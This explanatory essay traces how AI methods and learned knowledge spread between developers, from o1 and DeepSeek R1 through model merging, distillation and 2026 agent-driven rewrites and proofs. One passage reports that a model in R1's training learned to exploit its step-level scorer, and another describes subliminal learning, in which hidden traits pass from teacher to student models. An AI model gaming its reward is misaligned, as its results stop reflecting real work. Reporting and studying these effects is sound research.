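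Two months before o1 appeared, a newspaper reader could have found most of the insight behind it in an old paper. The idea of link ranking was similarly in print in the 1990s, but few people had a reason to pick it out.

OpenAI was itself the source of some of the leaks. Four people told Reuters that the company had privately told developers and others that much better reasoning was almost ready. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* that OpenAI had demonstrated the system to American officials and was using it to develop another model, Orion. A company can benefit from a private discovery in this way before selling it.

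### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released the o1 preview on 12 September 2024. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) identified it as Strawberry. With one attempt per problem on the AIME, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, the preview scored 44.6%, and the full o1, which customers could not yet use, scored 74.4%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. It also showed that scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. This finding was valuable to a rival deciding how much compute to risk. The announcement included a few full examples of the reasoning, which showed the model changing its approach.

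It did not explain how OpenAI scored the attempts, what questions it used or how large the model was. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full version, including competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts.

Even so, outsiders could now test o1 and knew the general approach. The programmer Simon Willison described o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*). A rival still had to decide what to reward. It could score every step of the reasoning, search through many possible steps as a Go program searches through moves, or score only the final answer.

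| Period | What rivals could learn | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2023 | Related research, but no news of OpenAI's progress | Unknown |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Rumours, and from July a hint about the method | Nearly ten months |
| September 2024 to January 2025 | A product to test, its scores and an outline of the method | Four months |
| From January 2025 | A detailed method and weights to download | |

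### Four months to match o1

The first rival previews appeared that autumn. DeepSeek put an early version of R1 online on 20 November, ten weeks after the o1 preview, and the Chinese company Alibaba released one called QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later. The full R1 followed in January 2025. Guo and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V3, their ordinary model built on the same base, and with the December version of o1:

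| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. R1 was about level with o1 in maths and programming contests and behind on science and facts. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions came out after R1's training, it solved 75% of the questions, compared with o1's 80%. That makes it unlikely that R1 had simply memorised old competition answers. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, so the product DeepSeek had matched was not OpenAI's best system.

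Four months probably understates how long DeepSeek spent on the work. It had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, well before o1. Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment on a small maths model from August 2024. They chose that model because its training text could not have contained any of o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. They don't make clear whether they ran the experiment before o1 came out. If they did, DeepSeek was already pursuing the right approach, and o1 mostly confirmed it.

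Going by the public dates, secrecy protected OpenAI's method for at least ten months, and the difficulty of copying it added only four more. But a rival who learned everything OpenAI knew in November 2023 might not have reproduced the method ten months sooner, because OpenAI was still developing it and there was no finished o1 to copy.

### What else DeepSeek needed

DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000. The figure covers 147,000 hours of chip time, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, to train R1-Zero and R1 and create some of their training data. It leaves out salaries, preliminary experiments and the base model, which has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion units of text. DeepSeek put the cost of training the base model at about $5.6 million, 19 times as much. A company without such a model would have had to spend more than $294,000 to match R1's abilities.

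The team had first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion weights or more.

A simple calculation suggests that weak models also struggle because they rarely solve a question even once. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they are equally bad, and the model learns nothing about which reasoning to prefer. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a question gets at least one of the 16 attempts right 93% of the time, but a model with a 0.1% chance does so only 1.6% of the time, so nearly all its compute is wasted.

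Guo and colleagues also had to assemble about 26,000 questions in maths, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with 17,000 programming problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. They left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. The official test cases for thousands of the programming problems were not public, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. The team kept the tests that distinguished known correct solutions from known wrong ones.

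Running the training loop efficiently was a large engineering job. Some attempts are far longer than others, so chips can sit idle while the last ones finish. Checking code is slow, so the engineers ran the checks while the chips did other work. They also moved each model out of the chips' memory as soon as its part of the cycle ended. The basic loop would work without these measures, but much more slowly.

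DeepSeek lost time on ideas that failed. Scoring each step of the reasoning worked poorly, though it sounds more informative than scoring the answer. The team found it hard to say what counts as a step or whether a step is right, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. Searching through possible steps also worked poorly, because a sentence can continue in vastly more ways than a board game. Anyone who had taken the name Q* as a hint to try search might have wasted months on it. By publishing these failures, DeepSeek told readers which difficulties to expect, which is close to what Collins had suggested after his sapphire study.

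R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its output was hard to read. To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. The resulting model scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning, training on 800,000 more examples and a final round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 79.8%, less than two points above R1-Zero. R1 improved much more on a test of open-ended requests, where it scored 92.3% compared with R1-Zero's 53.6%, and on Codeforces, where it beat 96% of human programmers compared with R1-Zero's 80%.

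The short insight accounts for nearly all of R1's ability in competition maths, at least for a company that already had the base model. Most of what made R1 pleasant to use came from ordinary engineering and data.

### Small reproductions

Other groups began trying the method within days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to teach a model with 3 billion weights a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. They reported spending less than $30 on compute. The puzzle is much easier than the AIME, which probably explains why such a small model could learn from its own attempts when DeepSeek's larger ones had not.

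Pan's group reproduced the insight behind R1 but not the whole model, so the $30 is closer to the cost of checking the idea than the cost of imitating R1. Cheap checks still matter, because a laboratory that has seen the effect on its own machines has much less reason to doubt it.

DeepSeek also tried the method on a medium-sized model with 32 billion weights. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47% on the AIME, close to the 50% scored by Alibaba's preview model of the same size. A third model of that size scored 72.6% after distillation, which meant training it on R1's written answers. A group that only wanted R1's abilities could download its weights instead of training a model, if it had enough chips to run them.

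### Parties, web pages and new jobs

The engineer Shawn Wang, co-host of an AI podcast, attributed the spread of unpublished ideas to "San Francisco parties". In Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, he said that people at different laboratories had studied or worked together and talked to each other. Staff also leave or lose their jobs and take what they learned to a competitor. Wang thought any valuable idea would get out, sometimes under another name.

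The Q* project fits this account only partly. Its name, purpose and eventually a broad description got out, but for most of a year no rival seems to have learned enough to release a similar model. OpenAI apparently kept the details from many of its staff, so they could not have passed them on in casual conversation.

Wang's co-host, the investor Alessio Fanelli, said that a general direction is much less useful without know-how. A company needs experts in algorithms, large computer systems and hardware, and someone with a good idea may not have all of these. The hosts thought that a spy who stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's email for months would still lack much of the practical knowledge needed to run huge groups of chips, some of it specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. They said the stolen model would also be about two years old by the time anyone got it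 running. Neither man worked at a leading laboratory, so these are informed opinions rather than first-hand accounts.

Knowledge can also spread through products. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in their base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add these deliberately. The base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. It could hardly have learned from o1 this way, since its knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1's release.

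Companies have responded by publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. Six months is longer than DeepSeek took to follow o1, so such a delay could protect a useful lead. But it works only while the company keeps quiet about the result, because rivals can learn from a product that there is something to look for.

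Hiring is harder to restrict. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta disputed. Over the following weeks Meta recruited several researchers who had worked on o1 and related models. Meta was more likely paying for their skill, their knowledge of what had failed, and their ability to find the next idea than for the basic insight, since anyone could read R1's training method by then.

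### Secrets a few lines long

About two months after R1's release, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of his industry's algorithms that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

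Amodei's $100 million figure is plausible, although he did not name a secret or a theft and was asking the American government for more help against Chinese espionage. A change that cuts the compute for a training run by 10% saves $100 million if the run costs $1 billion, and Amodei said that costs were heading towards that level. The same change would save about $29,000 on DeepSeek's $294,000 run for R1. The value of a secret therefore depends on how much compute its owner has.

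That makes short secrets worth stealing mainly for other large companies, which are best able to use them at once because they have the chips.

Amodei said that DeepSeek's model fit an existing trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold every year. He was worried that a Chinese company had, for the first time, produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American ones. He argued that this made limits on chip exports more important, because a company with better methods can do even more with a large supply of chips. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, so he was not neutral, but his argument fits the evidence from GPT-3, where compute was the main obstacle for most groups.

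### What inside information is worth

Some staff at AI companies think their private knowledge is less useful than outsiders imagine. They say it helps them understand the risks of AI about as much as learning two or three months early what will become public or circulate as rumour anyway. Most employees know the secrets of only one company, and competition pushes that company to release its models soon after finishing them. Models with public weights have also stayed fairly close to the leading models despite using less compute, which would be surprising if the leading companies had many decisive secrets.

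This last argument is weaker than it looks. Training on the leaders' answers could have let those models score well even if their developers' own methods were far behind. And a competitor might pay a great deal for the details of a training algorithm, even though someone studying risk can usually ignore them.

Even when the typical delay is two or three months, a few delays can be much longer. An outsider who knew in November 2023 what Q* was would have been ten months ahead of the public on the most important change in training in years. Most other secrets from that period were probably worth far less.

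Researchers gain tacit knowledge by running experiments, and a rival can't get it by reading their company's documents. A rival with enough chips can run its own experiments, which is a large part of how DeepSeek caught up.

If AI sped up research, a company would build up many more private discoveries during the same short delay, as in the model of two competing teams. A company that far ahead would also feel less pressure to release its models, so the delay might grow.

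## Whether learned knowledge can be moved between AI systems

DeepSeek could follow OpenAI's o1 because the method behind it was an idea, which people can explain to one another. A model's learned knowledge is harder to pass on because it is stored in billions of weights that nobody can read. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have great trouble sharing what they had learned, while Hanson expected sharing to become easy once developers settled on common designs.

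Hanson was right about the designs, as nearly all leading language models are now transformers. Researchers have since tried several methods of moving knowledge between models. The methods differ mainly in how much the two models must have in common.

### Copying a whole model

Copying a model's weights file moves everything the model has learned, exactly and at once. Many recipients then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to specialise it. Fine-tuned versions are so common that *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) could use twelve public ones for each of four models from Meta and Alibaba.

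But a weights file is a complete system. A company that already has a good model can't use a rival's file to add one skill and leave everything else as it was. It can switch to the rival's model or run both.

### Adding and averaging weights

Hitit and colleagues wanted to know whether merging fine-tuned versions would produce a better model. In the simplest method, task arithmetic, a programmer subtracts the original weights from each fine-tuned version to find what fine-tuning changed, and then adds all the changes to the original:

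merged = original + (version 1 − original) + (version 2 − original) + …

If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.53 and 0.48 in two fine-tuned versions, it becomes 0.51 in the merged model.

The team merged random selections of two to twelve versions of a model and ran 16 standard tests on the results. Only one of the six merging methods, task arithmetic, reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1% on average. These versions were hard to merge because their developers had overlapping or conflicting aims. Earlier studies had found that a merged model can keep much of each specialised version's skills.

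The same subtraction can carry training from one generation of a model to the next. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the weight changes that had turned Meta's Llama 3.0 from a raw text predictor into an assistant and added them to the raw Llama 3.1, with no further training. Both models had 8 billion weights.

| Test | Raw Llama 3.1 | Raw Llama 3.1 plus 3.0's changes | Llama 3.0 assistant | Llama 3.1 assistant |
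|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4% | 83.3% | 76.6% | 80.5% |
| School maths | 56.6% | 79.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| Competition maths | 19.3% | 29.9% | 28.8% | 50.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.5% | 31.3% |

This produced a working assistant at almost no cost, but on most tests it was only about as good as the Llama 3.0 assistant, which anyone could already download. The reverse transfer was more useful. Adding Llama 3.1's fine-tuning changes to the raw Llama 3.0 raised its competition maths score from 17.3% to 44.7%, far above what Llama 3.0's own fine-tuning achieved.

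Lin and colleagues also tested how far apart the two models could be, using five training snapshots of one model, OLMo 2. The fourth snapshot scored 64.5% on school maths. Adding changes learned on the fifth raised this to 72.9%, but adding changes learned on the first, from much earlier in training, cut it to 27.5%.

Models that start from different random weights are usually even further apart. Suppose two tiny networks each have one unit that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs, but in opposite positions. They work equally well, yet averaging them position by position gives two units that each respond weakly to both animals. For this reason, most merging methods assume that the models share their starting weights and design, as *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes.

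Researchers can partly solve this problem by aligning the two networks before blending them. Theus (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, described the first successful blends of separately trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tried larger models, including separately trained versions of Pythia, an open model, with a billion weights each. Before blending two models, they rearranged the weights of both without changing what either one computed. Their figures for Pythia imply that the worst blend made without alignment gave the correct next piece of text, on average, about 1% of the probability that the original models gave it. With alignment, this rose to about 79%.

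The method also worked fairly well for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, but much less well for an OLMo model of about the same size. Even the good blends were slightly worse than the models they combined. The experiment is therefore evidence that separately trained models can be lined up, but not that a blend keeps all the knowledge in both models.

In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) moved weights between models of different sizes and designs. They matched units that responded similarly to the same text, then used the larger model's weights to change some of the smaller model's most active units. After further training, the smaller model did better in languages such as Cantonese and Thai than it did with the same training alone.

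### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a large table of weights W with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of eight, B and A together contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Developers can therefore share an adapter as a small file.

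Adapters come closest to the interchangeable parts that Hanson pictured, but each one normally works only with the model its developer trained it on, because it responds to signals inside that model, and signals in other models have different meanings. When a developer replaces the underlying model, users must retrain their adapters or discard them.

Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, tried to reuse adapters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in Qwen2.5-VL, a close relative that also handles images. They ran the same text through both models and fitted a formula that converts one model's internal signals into the other's. They then trained the converted adapters on new tasks. On most tasks, this worked better than starting with a new adapter. But the old adapters needed both conversion and more training, even between two such similar models.

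*Cross-LoRA* (2025) describes a more ambitious method that moves adapters between Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma without retraining. If this proves reliable across many tasks, a developer could buy an adapter made for one model and use it in another.

### Translating between models

Researchers can use embeddings to test part of Yudkowsky's argument about incompatible concepts. An embedding is a list of numbers that some models produce to represent the meaning of a text, and two models usually produce completely different lists for the same passage.

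*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's. The team trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages, so the training data included no passage embedded by both. The training rewarded translations that resembled the second model's own embeddings, kept similar passages close together and reproduced the original when translated back.

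The team tested this by translating an embedding and looking for its closest match among 8,192 genuine embeddings from the second model. Between IBM's Granite and Google's GTR, the closest match was the right passage 99% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. The lowest score for any pair of models in the main test was 82%.

Three of the five models in that test were derived from the same older model, BERT. The team could match embeddings between these three at least 99% of the time without any translation, so their common origin had already made their embeddings nearly compatible.

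The translator, trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia, worked much less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, its score fell to 60% from Granite to GTR and to 1% from GTR to another model, E5. An embedding also represents only what a passage means, so translating it does not give the second model the first one's ability to write a program or solve an equation. Still, at least for everyday subjects, the experiment is evidence against Yudkowsky's view that differences in internal language would be a severe barrier.

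### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation avoids the translation problem, because the student model learns from the teacher's outputs and stores the knowledge in its own way. The two models can have different sizes, designs and starting weights. For example, DeepSeek made its distilled model with 32 billion weights by training an Alibaba model on R1's answers.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also pick up traits that are not visible in its training data, which they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then often names the owl as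 its favourite animal. In Cloud's experiments this happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

Whether a student picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, but a student whose weights could all change did so only 3% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect depended on adapters. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Feng's team found the effect without adapters when they used far more data.

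Nief's team also found that the effect can be fragile. One of their student models mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when given the opening instruction used in training, but in less than 1% when given a different one.

Skills can pass in the same hidden way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student from the same base model, trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, improved its own counting accuracy by 16.8 points. In a repeat of the experiment with a new teacher and student, using adapters that changed only the attention weights, the student's accuracy rose by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training on a teacher's answers and 9.5% after.

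Other tests between unrelated models found little or no hidden transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports failed attempts to transfer preferences for three animals between Qwen and OLMo, in both directions. In the test where OLMo was meant to teach Qwen to like cats, Qwen's rate of choosing them fell from 2.0% to 1.2%.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer, using small Pythia models and many training runs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group. Among those students, the typical gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and were trained on their text in a different order, only 19% of students passed this test, with a typical gain of 0.8 points.

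Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and the advantage of using the same model as the teacher largely disappeared. But in one such test between Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing transferred once the team left out the probabilities of animal names, so much of that transfer was probably ordinary learning from visible clues. A rival that uses a commercial chatbot normally sees only the text, so it can distil what is visible in the answers but probably little that isn't, unless its own model has the same base.

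### Accusations of copying

A company that sells its model's answers also sells possible training data. In 2025, soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work.

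Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and one campaign attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*). American government agencies also accused six Chinese companies that month.

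These numbers are large enough to matter. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, and 16 million exchanges would be twenty times that. But the counts do not show how many of the exchanges the companies used in training, or how much their models improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on distillation.

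Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that distillation was standard practice and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models.

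Both sides agree that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It accuses rivals of distilling its models without permission and breaking its terms of service. Computer Weekly notes that American AI companies are also accused of using other people's data without permission. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export restrictions on China, so its figures need independent checking.

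### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023 a reviewer of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate judged five of its predictions clear enough to score. The reviewer found that Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end and that AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson was right that developers would share improvements in algorithms, that they would share what their models had learned, and that compute would matter far more than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human.

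Readers objected to some of these scores. On compute, one pointed out that running a finished model takes far less computation than training it, and that some language models already ran on laptops. The reviewer replied that those models were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning as a person does.

The score for sharing learned knowledge was more controversial. The reviewer argued that developers routinely reused trained networks for new tasks, connected language models to image models, and averaged the weights of related models. Critics answered that laboratories mostly trained each new model from scratch and threw the old one away, as one would expect if Yudkowsky were right. They also thought that most large language models couldn't share knowledge because they would need a common starting model. Another reader suggested that nobody combined them because most had been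 trained on much the same text, so there was little to gain.

Experiments since then support parts of both positions. Yudkowsky underestimated how easily learned knowledge would move between systems. Anyone can copy an open model, distillation works between models with different designs, and vec2vec learned to translate between models without matched examples. Hanson's comparison with other industries suggested that a large market in interchangeable pieces of knowledge would develop, but none has. Merging versions of a model adds little when they come from many developers, and an adapter usually works only with its original model or a close relative.

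Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species that share genes only among their own members. The comparison describes adapters quite well, though methods such as Cross-LoRA may change that. It doesn't fit distillation, because a student model can learn from an unrelated teacher model.

How much rivals can learn from a leader's model therefore depends largely on what the leader releases. If it publishes the weights, they can have all the model's learned knowledge within days. If it sells only the model's answers, they can distil some of the model's skills, but they need a capable model of their own, the compute to train it and enough useful answers. If the leader keeps the model private, they have to do all the training themselves.

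## AI agents that rebuild software and proofs, 2026

During 2026, AI agents took over much of the work of rewriting large programs and searching for mathematical proofs. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and checking the results as it goes. If agents can rebuild a module in days, a leading team gets less protection from having spent years on it. A short hint also becomes more valuable to anyone who can put thousands of agents to work on it.

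### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand. He did it in 11 days with agents running Anthropic's Claude.

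Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the old code into Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Early on they overwrote one another's work, so he had to change their instructions. At least two agents reviewed each piece of new code without seeing the reasoning behind it. One reviewer caught a mistake that would have released the same memory twice, in code that looked plausible and passed Rust's automatic checks.

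The translation took about two days, but none of it worked at first. Agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the program from compiling, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time was spent making the program pass its tests.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a reason to make the company's model look good. But Anthropic put the new version into its own coding tool in June, about six weeks after he began, and hardly any users noticed. Willison (2026) puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000 at customer prices. If a rewrite by hand took a small team of four engineers a year, at $250,000 each, it would have cost about six times as much.

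### What a competitor would have lacked

Sumner was rebuilding his own program, Bun, and deliberately kept the design the same. The old code recorded five years of design decisions, and his test suite makes a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. The agents therefore knew what to build and could quickly find out which parts were wrong. That saves a lot of work, as it did for Hora the watchmaker.

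A competitor normally has neither the code nor the tests, though Bun's code is public. A competitor without them can still run the finished product, have agents try thousands of inputs, and compare the results with those from its own version. Compaq's engineers did something similar by hand when they wrote a program that behaved like IBM's.

Copying a program from outside works best for ordinary use. Many of the bugs that Sumner lists from a single release appeared only when a program did things in an unusual order, such as resetting a data stream while something was still writing to it. A competitor that compared only common cases would miss the fixes and have to rediscover the bugs. Sumner's rebuild is therefore good evidence that translating a program has become cheap, but weaker evidence that copying one from outside has.

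### A rumour and 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations could break down and predict infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that this can happen in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The question is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

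According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, when the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a much stronger model since 28 August and set it to work on all the open problems. Separate groups of agents tried every version of the Navier–Stokes question, some looking for a proof that smooth solutions always exist and others for a case where they break down. About 100 agents first found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. A group of about 10,000 found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

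The rumour referred to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. In August they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, but they had not yet published it. The rumour was wrong because they had not solved Navier–Stokes.

Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster said he had heard that OpenAI knew of their progress and had adopted the same method. He became suspicious when OpenAI told him its proof used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. He had also put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. But he wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone.

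OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and pointed out that its own Euler proof, unlike theirs, needed no outside force. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system (Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). The two sides also disagree about whether Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, tried to deny Alpöge credit. Bubeck says he did not, though he has apologised for one remark (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*).

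If OpenAI's account is right, a false rumour of success was enough to persuade the company to spend the money, much as Hiroshima persuaded governments to pay for bomb programmes. Sam Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour contained no method, but the agents did not need one because they could try every version of the problem. OpenAI might have tested its new model on these problems soon anyway, so nobody can tell how much difference the rumour made.

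If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, the word "forced" may have been the only extra information OpenAI needed. Two of the official problem's four versions allow a smooth outside force, so a team that had divided its agents equally among the four could have halved its effort by dropping the other two. Knowing which strategy to follow could have saved more effort, but that strategy was already in print. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A leak would then mainly have drawn OpenAI's attention to one published idea among many.

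The drafts in Codex would have revealed much more than a hint. If OpenAI had trained its model on them, this would be a case of copying a written method. Dated prompts and training records could help settle what happened. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

Following up the rumour was expensive on either account, and most university departments could not have afforded it. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026)) and estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens (the small units of text that models write), nearly 190 times as many as Sumner's agents did.

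Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that researchers now have a reason to stop sharing promising research directions at all. Secrecy used to matter mostly after a team had a result, but if a rival can overtake a project within a week of hearing about it, a team has to hide what it is working on.

### Reworking a proof in weeks

In early October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that computers can multiply matrices, or tables of numbers, in fewer steps than previously known. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps. The ordinary method has ω = 3, and decades of work had lowered ω to about 2.371. OpenAI's proof lowered it to at most 9/4, or 2.25.

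Outside researchers soon proved the result in their own ways. On 22 October Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it from the complex numbers to every number system that mathematicians call a field. They also proved that no combination of the same ingredients could give a better result. Eight days later Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm, whereas OpenAI had proved only that one must exist. Pass's algorithm would be far too slow for tables of any practical size. By 9 November Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, had replaced one of the main tools in the proof.

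The proof also turned out to rest on a short idea. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, reduced the central advance to one lemma, a small result that mathematicians use to prove larger ones. In 1987 Volker Strassen had studied a cheap calculation made of two small matrix multiplications that share some of their numbers. They look as if they should combine into one larger multiplication, but the shared numbers are in columns in one and in rows in the other. The lemma removes this mismatch at almost no cost when a mathematician works with very many copies at once. It gives

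$$\omega \leq \frac{3\log(q+1)}{\log(2q)}$$

where q is the size of the small multiplications. With q = 3 the limit is about 2.32, compared with the 2.48 that Strassen got from the same calculation. The lemma and a construction from 1987 are therefore enough to beat every improvement that people made in the 39 years between. OpenAI reached 2.25 by starting from a better construction.

Specialists had known about the mismatch since at least 1990, so the lemma was evidently very hard to find. Other specialists could still use it within weeks of seeing it, because they had the full argument in writing, and it was only 13 pages long according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). A proof is also easier to pass on than a laser, because a reader can check every step without the author's equipment.

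People can overlook important results in a published proof. On 24 November OpenAI released a long preprint proving that 9/4 is the exact answer. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one of its intermediate steps may answer a different question, open since the early 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to check a list for duplicates. OpenAI had not announced this, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had realised its importance (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*). Independent specialists still have to verify that step, which the computer-checked part of the work does not fully cover. As AI systems produce more proofs than experts can read, some published insights may go unused for a long time.

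### Keeping the topic secret

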